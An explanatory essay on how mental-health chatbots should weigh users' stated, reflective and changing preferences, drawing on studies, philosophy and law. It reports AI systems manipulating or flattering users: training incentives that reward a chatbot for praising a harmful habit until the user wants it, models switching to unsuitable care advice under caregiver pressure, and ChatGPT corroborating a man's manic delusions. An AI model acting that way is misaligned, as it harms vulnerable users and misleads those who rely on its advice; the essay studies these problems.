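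An inference about what a user would endorse can justify only limited steps, because it will often be wrong. Suppose 1,000 people have each asked a chatbot the same health question ten nights in a row, and 800 of them would, on reflection, want it to stop reassuring them. If it stopped for everyone, it would refuse 200 people reassurance that they would still want after careful thought. Asking everyone would take a minute of each person's time. The inference is therefore a good reason to ask, to mention that the relief tends to fade, or to offer another kind of help along with the answer. These steps do little harm when the inference is wrong, and the user can see and reject them.

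Asking people what they endorse has its own weaknesses. They agree out of politeness, and the wording of the question can sway them, as Velleman's objection to Brandt suggests. A chatbot that has talked to Ruth every night for months may have helped form the opinion it asks her for. She could answer again after living with the rule for a few weeks.

In an emergency there may be no time to ask, but the danger justifies acting without any claim that the person would approve. The chatbot can raise Daniel's thoughts of death with him for that reason. His views on therapy are harder to interpret, because hopelessness may distort what he says now, and the chatbot can only guess what he would say after recovering. If he told someone before he became ill how he would want to be helped, that deserves more weight than the guess.

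## When the system changes what its user wants

Suppose Ruth keeps to her Sunday rule for six weeks and then says she is glad she did. She may be glad because she is less afraid. But if the chatbot praised the rule every night, she may be glad only because of the praise. Therapy raises the same doubt, because its purpose is to change what people believe and want. A patient who used to value safety above everything, and now values going out, will judge the treatment by the new values, so their approval may show that the treatment helped or only that it changed their values.

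Users' approval is a risky target for training because a system can score well either by giving people what they want or by changing what they want through their use of it, which is called a preference shift.

### Coming to prefer AI

Shi and colleagues asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. In two experiments, they then randomly assigned each person a partner for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of that choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

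People who had chosen the AI and got it found the conversation more empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying than people who talked to a human did, and were keener to continue. People who had wanted a human but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than those who talked to a human, but their other ratings were no higher. A language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic in both groups, so the difference probably came from what people expected. A developer who tests a chatbot on volunteers may therefore overestimate how much it will please patients who use it only because they can't get a therapist.

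At the start, about 68% of those who went on to talk to the AI wanted AI, as did about 62% of those who went on to talk to a human. Afterwards, 70.1% of the first group and 45.5% of the second said they would choose AI over a human stranger next time. Most of the final gap came from people who talked to a human and then moved towards humans.

Some of this change in preferences seems to come from people learning that their expectations were wrong, which is a good reason to change one's mind. People who had wanted a human found the AI more supportive than they had expected, and people who talked to a human found their partner much less judgmental than they had feared.

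The 28-day ChatGPT trial is harder to explain this way. Before and after the trial, Shi and colleagues asked participants whether they would choose AI to discuss personal issues. They asked the same about choosing a human as a separate question, so participants could say yes to both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
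| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The overall changes were small, at 0.12 standard deviations in each direction. But the researchers had assigned the topics at random, and after adjustment for people's starting preferences, the odds of choosing AI at the end were three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. Personal conversations also made people less likely to choose a human, although the trial had taught them nothing new about humans and they could have kept both options. (Kirk and colleagues likewise found that a month with a friendly model increased interest in future AI companionship.)

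These are survey answers, and nobody checked whom participants turned to afterwards. Still, if a company asked the personal group at the end of the month whether they liked having an AI to confide in, it would be asking people whose preferences a month of use had already changed.

### Exposure and personalisation

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot changes people more if it knows them. The study, run at Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model had no information from earlier sessions for a third of them, summaries of their previous conversations for another third, and a profile based on a long questionnaire for the rest.

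Most of the changes came with repeated use and were similar in all three groups. People felt closer to the model each day and found it more competent and useful. By the end, they were also more willing to say that it is acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot or tell it intimate things. Personalisation didn't make them feel any closer to it.

It did seem to affect their willingness to ask other people for advice. Over the five days, people whose model had no personal information became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts, as did people whose model remembered past conversations. People with the questionnaire-based model stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts as they had been. They ended up 0.29 standard deviations more comfortable asking experts than the group whose model had no personal information. The difference for friends was similar but not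 quite statistically significant.

Only the differences between groups are good evidence of cause and effect. Everyone in the trial used AI, so the fall in comfort might have happened anyway, perhaps because five days of thinking about difficult relationships put people off asking. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so is less likely to replace a human adviser. Their explanation is a guess, but the result is evidence against the view that the more a chatbot knows about its users, the more it draws them away from other people.

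### Which Ruth keeps the score

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem mathematically. Standard training assumes that a person has one fixed reward function, which gives a score to everything the system does. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and which the system's actions can change. Over two months, the total is:

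score = R_θ(month 1) + R_θ(month 2)

The difficulty is choosing which θ to use. Suppose Ruth starts out wanting to stop her nightly checking. Each month, the chatbot can either avoid influencing her opinion of checking or praise it as sensible vigilance. After a month of praise, she agrees with the chatbot and wants more praise. Her score for a month without influence would fall from +2 to −4, and her score for a month of praise would rise from −2 to +8.

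| Whose preferences score the two months | Left alone throughout | Praised throughout | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth at the start | 2 + 2 = 4 | −2 − 2 = −4 | Left alone |
| Ruth as she is when each month begins | 2 + 2 = 4 | −2 + 8 = 6 | Praised |
| Ruth at the end | 2 + 2 = 4 | 8 + 8 = 16 | Praised |

(Plans that switch halfway never score highest.) Scoring each month by Ruth's preferences at the time rewards the chatbot for accepting one bad month in order to create a Ruth who is easier to please, even though the method seems to respect the person living through that month. Scoring by her final preferences is worse, because the new Ruth approves even of the month in which the old Ruth objected. Carroll and colleagues compare the first method to recommender systems trained on clicks over time, and the second to standard RLHF, where a reply may already have influenced the people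 who rate it.

Using Ruth's initial preferences avoids this problem but causes others. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user called Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging these patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Serving initial preferences can also change users in ways they dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he hates it.

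Carroll and colleagues consider eight rules. One optimises only the next step, which removes the reward for slow manipulation but not for clickbait, because clickbait works at once. Another uses the preferences people would have developed without the system, so the system gets no reward for improving them. A third uses one privileged set of preferences, such as those of a fully informed adviser, but people disagree about what such an adviser would want.

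The most cautious rule allows a plan only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would like it at least as much as the system doing nothing. At the start, Ruth prefers being left alone, so this rule forbids the praise. It would also forbid a great deal of therapy. Suppose Ruth starts out dreading exposure exercises and wants the chatbot to drop the subject. It encourages her anyway, she tries them, and after a month she is glad and wants more encouragement. Every number in the table can stay the same, so each rule either allows both the flattery and the treatment or forbids both.

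Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two mathematically identical examples. In one, a system shows a man conspiracy theories until he wants more of them. In the other, an AI trainer nudges a tired woman to get off the sofa until she is glad of the nudges. Most people would object to the first and many would welcome the second, so a developer can't tell from the scores alone which influence is acceptable. The developer also needs to know how the change came about, or whether the person is better off by a measure that doesn't depend on their new preferences.

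### Scoring by the final preferences, with limits

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will influence what people want, and try to keep the influence within limits. They would have a system aim at a person's true wellbeing over time, which it can only estimate, subject to several constraints. The one they call reflective endorsement uses the person's preferences at the end:

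D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened, θ_T is what the person prefers at the end, D is how dissatisfied they are when they look back with those preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed.

The flattered Ruth passes easily because she looks back with no dissatisfaction. Kanwal and Tran's constraint is a limit rather than a target, so a system gains nothing by making her more enthusiastic than she needs to be. But if honest treatment would leave her slightly too dissatisfied to pass, the system could meet the limit by changing her standards. On its own, this constraint therefore doesn't avoid the problem that Carroll and colleagues found in final preferences.

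Another, more important constraint limits how far and how fast a person's preferences may move from where they would have been under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. Suppose Ruth rates nightly checking as 5 out of 10 for how sensible it is, and would still do so if left alone. Praise would raise her rating to 9, and exposure would lower it to 1. A limit of 3 points rules out both, because the formula measures the size of a change, not its direction.

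Kanwal and Tran allow other baselines, and suggest a human tutor as the baseline for education. Suppose the baseline for Ruth is a competent therapist, who would bring her down to 2. Exposure by chatbot then differs from the baseline by 1 point and passes, while praise differs by 7 and fails. This is the right result, but it requires someone to have already decided what good treatment does to a patient's preferences. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for problems such as addiction, and they let others choose the baseline and the limits.

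They also require that the system not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. This would stop a chatbot from persuading Ruth that nightly checking catches tumours early, but not from telling her that careful people take no chances, which is closer to a value than a fact.

### Choosing for a future self

In a 2014 book, the philosopher L. A. Paul discussed this problem in transformative experiences such as having a first child. People can't know beforehand what the experience will be like for them, and it may change what they care about, so they can't simply consult their present values and predict whether they will be happy. Paul suggested that they can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover the new life and who they will become in it. Someone who has been anxious since childhood may be unable to imagine living without the fear, but they could still choose treatment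 because they want to find out what that life would be like.

Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the idea to nudges, small changes in how options are presented that steer people without forcing them. A common test of a nudge is whether it makes people better off by their own judgment. According to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, Paul and Sunstein object that when a nudge leads to a transformative experience, people may approve of it only because it changed their values. The flattered Ruth is an example of this.

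Pettigrew's own answer is that, in a choice such as whether to adopt a child, he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. He developed this view after spending a long time on that decision. His method in *Choosing for Changing Selves* combines a person's current beliefs about what will happen with a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value.

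One way to apply this to Ruth is to have the selves who would exist under each plan score that plan. If the chatbot leaves her alone, she doesn't change, and the score is 4. If it praises her, the earlier Ruth gives −4 and the later Ruth gives 16, which average 6 with equal weights. Praise therefore scores higher than leaving her alone unless the earlier Ruth has at least 60% of the weight. This method is much fairer than letting the final self decide everything, but a system that can choose which future self comes to exist can create one whose preferences are strong enough to outweigh the others'. The method also assumes that both selves score on the same scale, though nothing guarantees that the later Ruth's 8 is four times as strong as the earlier Ruth's 2.

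A natural solution is to give no weight to users' views after manipulation has changed them. That requires a way to recognise manipulation without relying on those changed views.

### Tests of a legitimate change

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* says an AI can go wrong both by causing illegitimate changes in people's values and by preventing legitimate ones. For training, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests weighting a user's answers differently when their moral preferences have legitimately changed, and using methods that tolerate noise when the answers merely fluctuate. Someone must first decide which kind of change has occurred. Sharma and colleagues had to do this when they looked for conversations in which Claude had distorted a user's values. They counted a change as genuine moral learning if the user reflected on the AI's view, integrated it thoughtfully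 and felt that the result represented their own values. Thoughtful reflection is a helpful sign, but users who have been won over by flattery may also feel that their new values are their own.

Four other tests are prior consent, transparency, reversibility, and approval from both the earlier and the later self. Their results differ in four cases.

| Case | Did the person agree beforehand? | Do they know what is happening? | Can they stop or go back? | Do both selves approve? |
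|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth agrees to exposure after a full explanation, and improves | Yes | Yes | She can stop at any time | Yes |
| The chatbot secretly rations reassurance, and Ruth improves | No | No | Not easily, since she doesn't know | Of the result, but perhaps not the method |
| The chatbot praises checking until Ruth agrees | No | Probably not | Possibly, if she hears another view | No, only the later one |
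| A month of personal chats makes someone less willing to confide in humans | To the chats, but not to the change | Probably not | Probably, but the trial didn't test it | Nobody asked |

Prior consent gives people the most control over their own lives. It also protects against a system that changes what people want and then uses their approval to justify the change. But people can't give fully informed consent to a life they can't imagine, and Daniel may refuse treatment out of hopelessness. People can also withdraw consent, as Ruth would if she cancelled her Sunday rule on a calm afternoon.

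Transparency means telling people what change the system is trying to bring about, and how. A method that works only while it is hidden deserves suspicion. Exposure therapy works even though therapists explain it to patients before starting. However, disclosure doesn't always remove the influence. Sycophantic replies still influenced people when Cheng and colleagues labelled them as coming from an AI, though a label warning of flattery might have worked better. Transparency is also difficult when nobody intended the change. The researchers in the 28-day trial weren't trying to turn anyone away from humans, but a company that knows about the result could tell its users.

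Reversibility limits the damage when the other tests fail. Shi and colleagues' shorter experiments are mildly encouraging, because a five-minute conversation with a stranger made people who had chosen AI more willing to choose a human next time. A system can also make it easier to go back by letting people find and delete personal information they have shared, as Akbulut and colleagues recommend. But some good changes are permanent. Ruth can't unlearn that she can bear an evening of uncertainty. The test is therefore more useful for the process than for the result, to check whether Ruth could slow the change down, redirect it or leave while it was happening. Attachment to the chatbot would make leaving harder, even if the screen always showed a button to leave.

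Approval from both selves is the hardest test for a manipulator to pass, because the earlier self has a veto. It is less restrictive than Carroll and colleagues' most cautious rule, since it requires approval from two actual selves instead of every self the system could produce. It still blocks exposure if Ruth dreads it, though she might agree to a single session to find out what it is like, even while objecting to the exercises.

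The later self's answer also depends on when and how somebody asks. If the chatbot asks Ruth at the end of a warm conversation, her approval means little. A better method would be to record her aims before she starts, pause the chatbot for two weeks at the end, and have someone else ask her to judge the change against both her old aims and her new ones. A temporary influence might fade during the pause, but a lasting one wouldn't. If Ruth still believed that careful people check every night, we would learn only that the chatbot had persuaded her, and her original statement that she wanted to stop checking would be the best evidence that something had gone wrong.

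## Who may decide when the goals conflict

When Ruth's original aims conflict with her later opinions, somebody has to decide which the chatbot should follow. That could be Ruth, her doctor, the company or a legislature. Doctors and patients have long faced similar conflicts, and medicine has principles for settling them, but these assume a professional who can meet the patient.

### Four models of the doctor's role

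*Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) describes four ideals of how doctors and patients should make decisions. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about the patient's values. The last column applies them to Daniel, who has told a chatbot he would rather not bother with therapy.

| Model | Assumption about the patient's values | What the doctor does | What a chatbot would do with Daniel |
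|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Doctor and patient share objective standards of what is best | Chooses a treatment and presents facts that encourage consent | Mentions only the facts that favour therapy, and starts the exercises |
| Informative | The patient knows them and lacks only facts | Gives all the relevant facts and carries out the patient's choice | Explains how well each option works, then accepts his refusal |
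| Interpretive | They are unclear and may conflict | Helps the patient work out what they want and which treatment fits | Asks what matters to him, and points out that he keeps mentioning his friends |
| Deliberative | They can develop through discussion | Also argues for the health-related values that seem most worthwhile | Argues that his friendships are worth the effort of therapy, then leaves the decision to him |

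The informative model is closest to following stated preferences, and the paternalistic model is closest to pursuing clinical outcomes. The interpretive and deliberative models both aim at something like reflective endorsement, but the deliberative model also lets the doctor argue about what the patient should endorse.

Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model. They think autonomy includes examining one's own desires, and that good doctors already try to persuade patients to care more about their health and, for example, give up smoking. But they accept the paternalistic model in emergencies, when waiting for consent could cause irreversible harm, and the informative model for a single visit to a walk-in clinic. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that has never talked to Daniel should mostly inform him, because it knows too little to interpret his values. Months of remembered conversations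 would give it more evidence of what he values.

One objection to the interpretive and deliberative models is that doctors lack the time for them, but a chatbot doesn't have this limit. Another is that doctors may impose their own values on patients who are too ill or uncertain to resist. This objection is more serious for a chatbot, because patients can look for a doctor whose outlook suits them, whereas one popular chatbot could press the same values on millions of people.

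Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, had GPT-4 write a conversation in the style of each model, using Emanuel and Emanuel's example of a woman with breast cancer. In the 1992 paper, the paternalistic doctor recommends removing only the lump and adding radiation, because survival is the same as with mastectomy and the cosmetic result is better. GPT-4's paternalistic doctor recommended mastectomy. Both doctors claimed to know what was best for her, so telling an AI to do what is best for the patient doesn't settle which treatment it should recommend. GPT-4 also wrote the patient's lines, so the exercise can't show how real patients would respond. Zohny and colleagues suggest letting patients choose the style they want, but Daniel might choose the one that never challenges him.

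### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with or steering a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* explains two forms with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage and is acting voluntarily. If he knows and still wants to cross, they must let him. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway.

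A separate distinction is between weak paternalists, who interfere only when people choose means that will defeat their own ends, and strong paternalists, who also override the ends. Suppose the evidence showed that reassurance prolongs health anxiety. If Ruth asked for reassurance because she wanted lasting calm, a weak paternalist could withhold it. If she knew the relief wouldn't last and preferred ten minutes of comfort anyway, only a strong paternalist would. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* similarly separates judging people by a standard within their own outlook, which can include their ideal self, from judging them by an outside standard. Withholding reassurance because Ruth herself wants to stop seeking it would be internal paternalism, while withholding it to lower a questionnaire score she doesn't care about would be external.

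Several arguments support a right to choose badly. People usually know more about their lives than those who would overrule them, so a general policy of interfering may do more harm than good. Interference also reduces people's autonomy, which objective-list theorists count as part of wellbeing. Kantian philosophers add that overruling a competent adult is disrespectful even when it works. Arneson (1998) notes in *Paternalism* that this kind of right to autonomy doesn't depend on the consequences.

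Defenders of paternalism reply that some choices destroy the ability to make later ones. Mill himself thought nobody should be free to sell themselves into slavery. Another argument is that people who know they could become depressed would agree in advance to a brief intervention if they became suicidal, so that somebody could check whether illness was affecting their judgment. This argument supports a short delay much better than months of unwanted treatment. The case for interfering is therefore strongest when the harm is grave and permanent and there is real doubt about whether the choice is voluntary, and Ruth's nightly question meets neither condition.

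But a right to choose badly doesn't oblige anyone to help. If a chatbot openly declines to discuss tumours for a fortieth night, Ruth can still look up her symptoms or phone a helpline. If it secretly gives her vaguer answers, she doesn't know to look elsewhere, so it interferes with her choice. Open refusal is therefore easier to justify than secret vagueness, though less so when the user has nobody else to ask.

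### Decision-making capacity

The law gives adults a right to make bad decisions about their own treatment as long as they have the capacity to decide. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that they do. To show otherwise, an assessor must establish that an impairment of the mind or brain leaves the person unable to do at least one of four things:

- understand the relevant information
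- remember it for long enough to decide
- use or weigh it
- communicate a decision.

American clinicians use similar criteria. An unwise choice does not prove incapacity, and the assessor must first give the person practical help with deciding.

A person has or lacks capacity for a particular decision at a particular time. Ruth almost certainly has the capacity to ask about her headache, even when she is frightened. Daniel can understand and remember the facts about therapy, so any doubt would be about whether hopelessness stops him from weighing them.

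*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose capacity changed within weeks. He had taken a large dose of psilocybin, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and slept about five hours in total over six nights. He came to believe that his brain had rewired itself to perfection, and he talked at length to ChatGPT, which called his experiences an awakening. After going to hospital, he refused the antipsychotic olanzapine and said the chatbot's advice had influenced him.

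Doctors judged that he lacked the capacity to consent to admission, and detained him under mental health law. His care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT", and his family restricted his access to a laptop. Shah and Morrin acknowledge that this limited his right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights. They consider it justified because he lacked the capacity to decide about using the chatbot, and because the restriction was narrow, temporary and under review. He improved over two weeks, and the restriction continued with his consent.

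During a later voluntary stay in a private hospital, he was mildly manic, had poor insight into his condition and again refused olanzapine. Poor insight had counted against his capacity the first time, but clinicians now found that he had the capacity to refuse. They stopped the olanzapine, and he recovered over the next few weeks. The case can't show that restricting the chatbot helped, because he also had medication, sleep and therapy. Drugs are also more likely than ChatGPT to have caused his illness.

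### Why a chatbot can't easily assess capacity

When the man asked ChatGPT what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, and took his question as a sign that he had some. It had only his words to go on. Clinicians could hear how fast he talked, and they learned from his partner how he had changed. They could also explain a treatment, ask him to repeat the explanation, and return the next day. A chatbot can do part of this, but it can't easily tell whether someone is typing under pressure, copying answers or leaving out a week without sleep.

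Screening everyone would also produce many false alarms. Shah and Morrin cite an estimate by OpenAI that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector recognised 90% of these people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 630 of the 700 people with these signs and about 10,000 people without them, so only about 6% of its alarms would be correct. Some of those 630 people would still have the capacity to make the decision in question.

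A chatbot can avoid some of the worst mistakes without assessing capacity. It can decline to describe a grandiose belief as enlightenment, and can urge anyone who has barely slept for a week to see a doctor. These responses do little harm if the user is healthy. Locking someone out or contacting their partner does more harm when the suspicion is wrong, so it requires better evidence or the person's earlier permission.

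### Binding a later self

Some people with severe episodic illness want to use a self-binding directive, written while they are well, to ask clinicians to overrule their refusal of treatment during a future episode. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, the person writes the directive with the treatment team and can't revoke it in the circumstances it covers. The Netherlands has specific legislation for such directives.

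A 2017 survey asked members of the charity Bipolar UK about a statement that their care plan should apply even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 77% thought this was a good idea, 13% were unsure and 10% were against. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed the written reasons of 565 of them.

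| Reason or concern | In favour (463 people) | Unsure (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts my thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| My thinking can still be valid when I am ill | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| The statement would be hard to write or apply well | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| It would threaten rights, autonomy or respect | Under 1% | 19% | 40% |

Supporters often said their thinking changed completely. One wanted to die when depressed but not when well. Another already had such an arrangement, which let staff detain them, and wrote, "It gives back the power to me." One opponent valued their manic periods as happy and productive, and expected psychiatrists to disagree. Others worried that a statement would become outdated or that controlling relatives would influence it.

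The support is impressive partly because many respondents knew what compulsory treatment was like. Among those in favour, 36% had been involuntarily detained at least once, compared with 25% of those against. But only 5.6% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed the survey or its version for carers, and most of those who gave reasons were white British women. The question began by saying that some people think the statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. It also didn't mention compulsory treatment, so the results may overstate support for a directive that authorises such treatment.

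Suppose someone who has recovered from mania wants a similar setting in a chatbot. The setting might stop the chatbot from helping with resignation letters or large purchases during an episode, and let it message their partner. Judging by the survey, the person should write the setting when well, preferably with a clinician or a friend who can notice pressure from relatives. It should name specific signs, such as three nights with under four hours' sleep, and expire after six months unless the person renews it. The chatbot could act on those signs by asking the partner to check on the person, but someone who can see them should confirm that an episode has begun. The person also needs a way to challenge that judgment, because they may be busy and happy without being ill.

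Most respondents seemed to assume that a directive should apply only after they had lost the capacity to decide. Ruth's Sunday rule is different, because she still has capacity when she asks the chatbot to drop it on Tuesday night. The chatbot can still hold her to it, because declining to repeat an answer is far milder than injecting someone against their will. A delay might be fairest, so that if Ruth cancels the rule at eleven at night, it ends at noon the next day. Under either arrangement, users could still open a different chatbot.

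### People at risk who don't want a handoff

Many chatbots respond to suicidal thoughts by showing a crisis line number. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Just over half had had suicidal thoughts in the previous year. Participants ranked six possible responses to a user who discloses such thoughts. The most popular was to acknowledge the disclosure and then show crisis resources. Participants were divided on immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

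The researchers then compared two groups of three responses. One group offered crisis resources or a handoff to a human, and the other continued the conversation or tailored the help. For each participant, they calculated:

score = average rank of the three conversational responses − average rank of the three resource-or-handoff responses

Someone who ranked the resource-or-handoff responses first, second and third would score 5 − 2 = +3. A score of 0 means no overall preference. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk. On average, the people at highest risk therefore neither clearly favoured nor opposed outside help. Because the score combines crisis numbers with human contact, it doesn't measure how people felt about a handoff alone.

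On one interpretation, the chatbot should give less weight to these preferences as risk rises. Hopelessness can make help seem pointless, and a wrong decision could be fatal. Several people in Gergel and colleagues' study wanted others to overrule them at such times, and some were grateful to have survived earlier episodes. Annoying someone with an unnecessary handoff is a much smaller mistake than missing someone in immediate danger.

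The other interpretation is that people at higher risk know more about what happens after a referral. In the survey, 62.4% of participants turned to AI partly because they didn't want to burden or worry anyone, and 21.3% feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that being admitted to hospital would leave nobody to look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease. Most participants (71.3%) were already receiving therapy or psychiatric medication, so giving them a phone number might not solve the problem that brought them to a chatbot.

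Participants' reports of earlier conversations lend this some support. Nearly all who had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support thought it should do so, but these suggestions had no detectable association with contacting a professional afterwards. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. Chatbots may refer the people who find it hardest to seek help, so this doesn't prove that referrals fail. Participants also relied on memory.

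Two details weaken the case for dismissing their preferences as symptoms. The survey grouped people mainly by what had happened over the past year, and participants were answering questions about a hypothetical disclosure rather than seeking help in a crisis. Some were still very distressed, but others may have been giving something close to an advance instruction. The response they preferred may still not be the safest one, and the survey didn't test which responses keep people alive.

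Under both interpretations, a chatbot should try to get a human involved when someone is in immediate danger, even if that person objects. It can also keep talking to them meanwhile, explain what the person on the other end will do, and ask what makes contact difficult. The participant with the ill husband, for example, might need help finding someone to stay with him. For less urgent cases, *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) reports a proposal to let users add a trusted relative's contact details beforehand. The user would then have chosen in advance to allow that contact.

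### Relatives, carers and whoever pays

Ruth's decisions also affect her sister, who may get the phone call if the chatbot stops answering. Relatives know things a chatbot doesn't, as the man's partner did in Shah and Morrin's case. This is a good reason to ask them, with permission, what they have seen, but it doesn't entitle them to decide for a competent adult. Threats to someone else are an exception. Therapists in many places are allowed or required to warn a potential victim, and Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues found that writers on chatbot ethics are still debating whether AI should have a similar duty.

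Sometimes the person using the chatbot isn't the patient. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested AI advisers on 450 cases involving children, older adults and animals. Another language model played the caregiver, who was a parent, an adult child or an owner. In some conversations the caregiver asked for care that was worse for the patient than the recommended option, and in others the caregiver expressed no preference. An AI judge checked up to five replies in each conversation against clinical guidelines and other professional sources.

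All but one of the main models initially gave suitable advice in at least 88% of cases. Of the cases each model initially handled well, the share in which it had switched to unsuitable advice by the fifth reply was 10 to 51 percentage points higher when the caregiver preferred worse care than when the conversation was neutral. With this preference, Claude Sonnet 5 had switched in 7.1% of these cases after the first message, 42.0% after one follow-up and 70.2% by the fifth reply. GPT-5.6 Sol had switched in 33.9% by the fifth reply, and in 65.2% when the caregiver also stressed practical difficulties.

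Practical difficulties deserve attention, since a plan that an exhausted daughter can't carry out won't help her father. But the judge marked advice as unsuitable only if it put the patient at a meaningful clinical disadvantage. The caregivers were simulated and kept repeating their requests, so real families might get better advice. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations and also found more switching when the caregiver preferred worse care.

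Mishra and colleagues also gave the models 112 eldercare cases in two versions, with the same request coming from either the patient or the patient's adult child. The request increased unsuitable advice by about as much in both versions. Ethically, the two requests are very different. An older man has the right to refuse a treatment because he hates its side effects, even if refusing is a bad choice, but his son has no right to make a bad choice for him. Under medical guidance, doctors should follow what the patient is known to want or, if that isn't known, act in the patient's best interests. The models often didn't ask the adult child about the patient's wishes, so in those cases they couldn't have followed this guidance. An adviser should also be honest with the patient, and can respect his refusal without telling him that it is medically sensible.

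Companies and health services have interests in these conversations too. Emanuel and Emanuel mention a fifth, "instrumental" model, in which the doctor pursues a goal unrelated to the patient's values. Their examples are medical experiments, including the Tuskegee syphilis study, and they reject the model outright. *A Comprehensive Review of Acute Type A Aortic Dissection* treats it as a warning about AI that serves efficiency and cost savings instead of patients. The pressure can also be unintended, as in an example from Hofmann's *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* (2026), where hospital scheduling software maximises the number of patients seen and so pushes clinicians to spend less time discussing decisions with them.

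A health service can legitimately refuse to pay for a therapist if the money would help other patients more, but its chatbot shouldn't tell Daniel he doesn't need a therapist just to save money. Similarly, a company that benefits when Ruth keeps her subscription may decide what to sell, but it shouldn't let its commercial interests influence its judgment of what is good for her. Users can't easily detect this kind of steering, so they depend on outside rules.

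### What state laws decide

American states have begun to make some of these decisions, separately from the federal rules on medical devices. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy to the public. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping records, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions or detect emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

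A client can't waive the legislature's limits on AI that delivers therapy. If Ruth's therapist had a chatbot guide her through exposure exercises between sessions, the therapist would be breaking the law even if Ruth gave informed consent. The act does require consent when a professional uses AI on a recorded session, and clicking through general terms of use doesn't count.

The Illinois act is paternalistic towards adults who understand the risks of therapy chatbots and want to use them. Like many safety laws, it restricts sellers to protect buyers. The best defence is the soft paternalist argument that most people can't make an informed choice because they can't tell a good therapy chatbot from a dangerous one. That defence is weaker when a licensed therapist has chosen the product and supervises its use. The act also exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so its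 effect on general chatbots is less clear. It could prevent supervised use while people continue to use ChatGPT without supervision. The Illinois General Assembly has since considered a bill to exempt clinical research at academic medical centres.

California regulates conversations with companion chatbots rather than forbidding them. The governor approved SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), in October 2025, and most of its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. A summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship. The law exempts products such as customer-service bots.

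Under this law, companies must tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service, and they have extra duties towards users they know are children. People injured by a violation can sue. Adults remain free to choose an AI companion, so the law is closer to the informative model than Illinois's ban is.

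From July 2027, the California Legislature also requires companies to send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report covering their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. Varadarajan and colleagues' results suggest that the state should also find out whether people reach help after a referral, since a company could follow its protocol while most users ignored the phone number it showed them.

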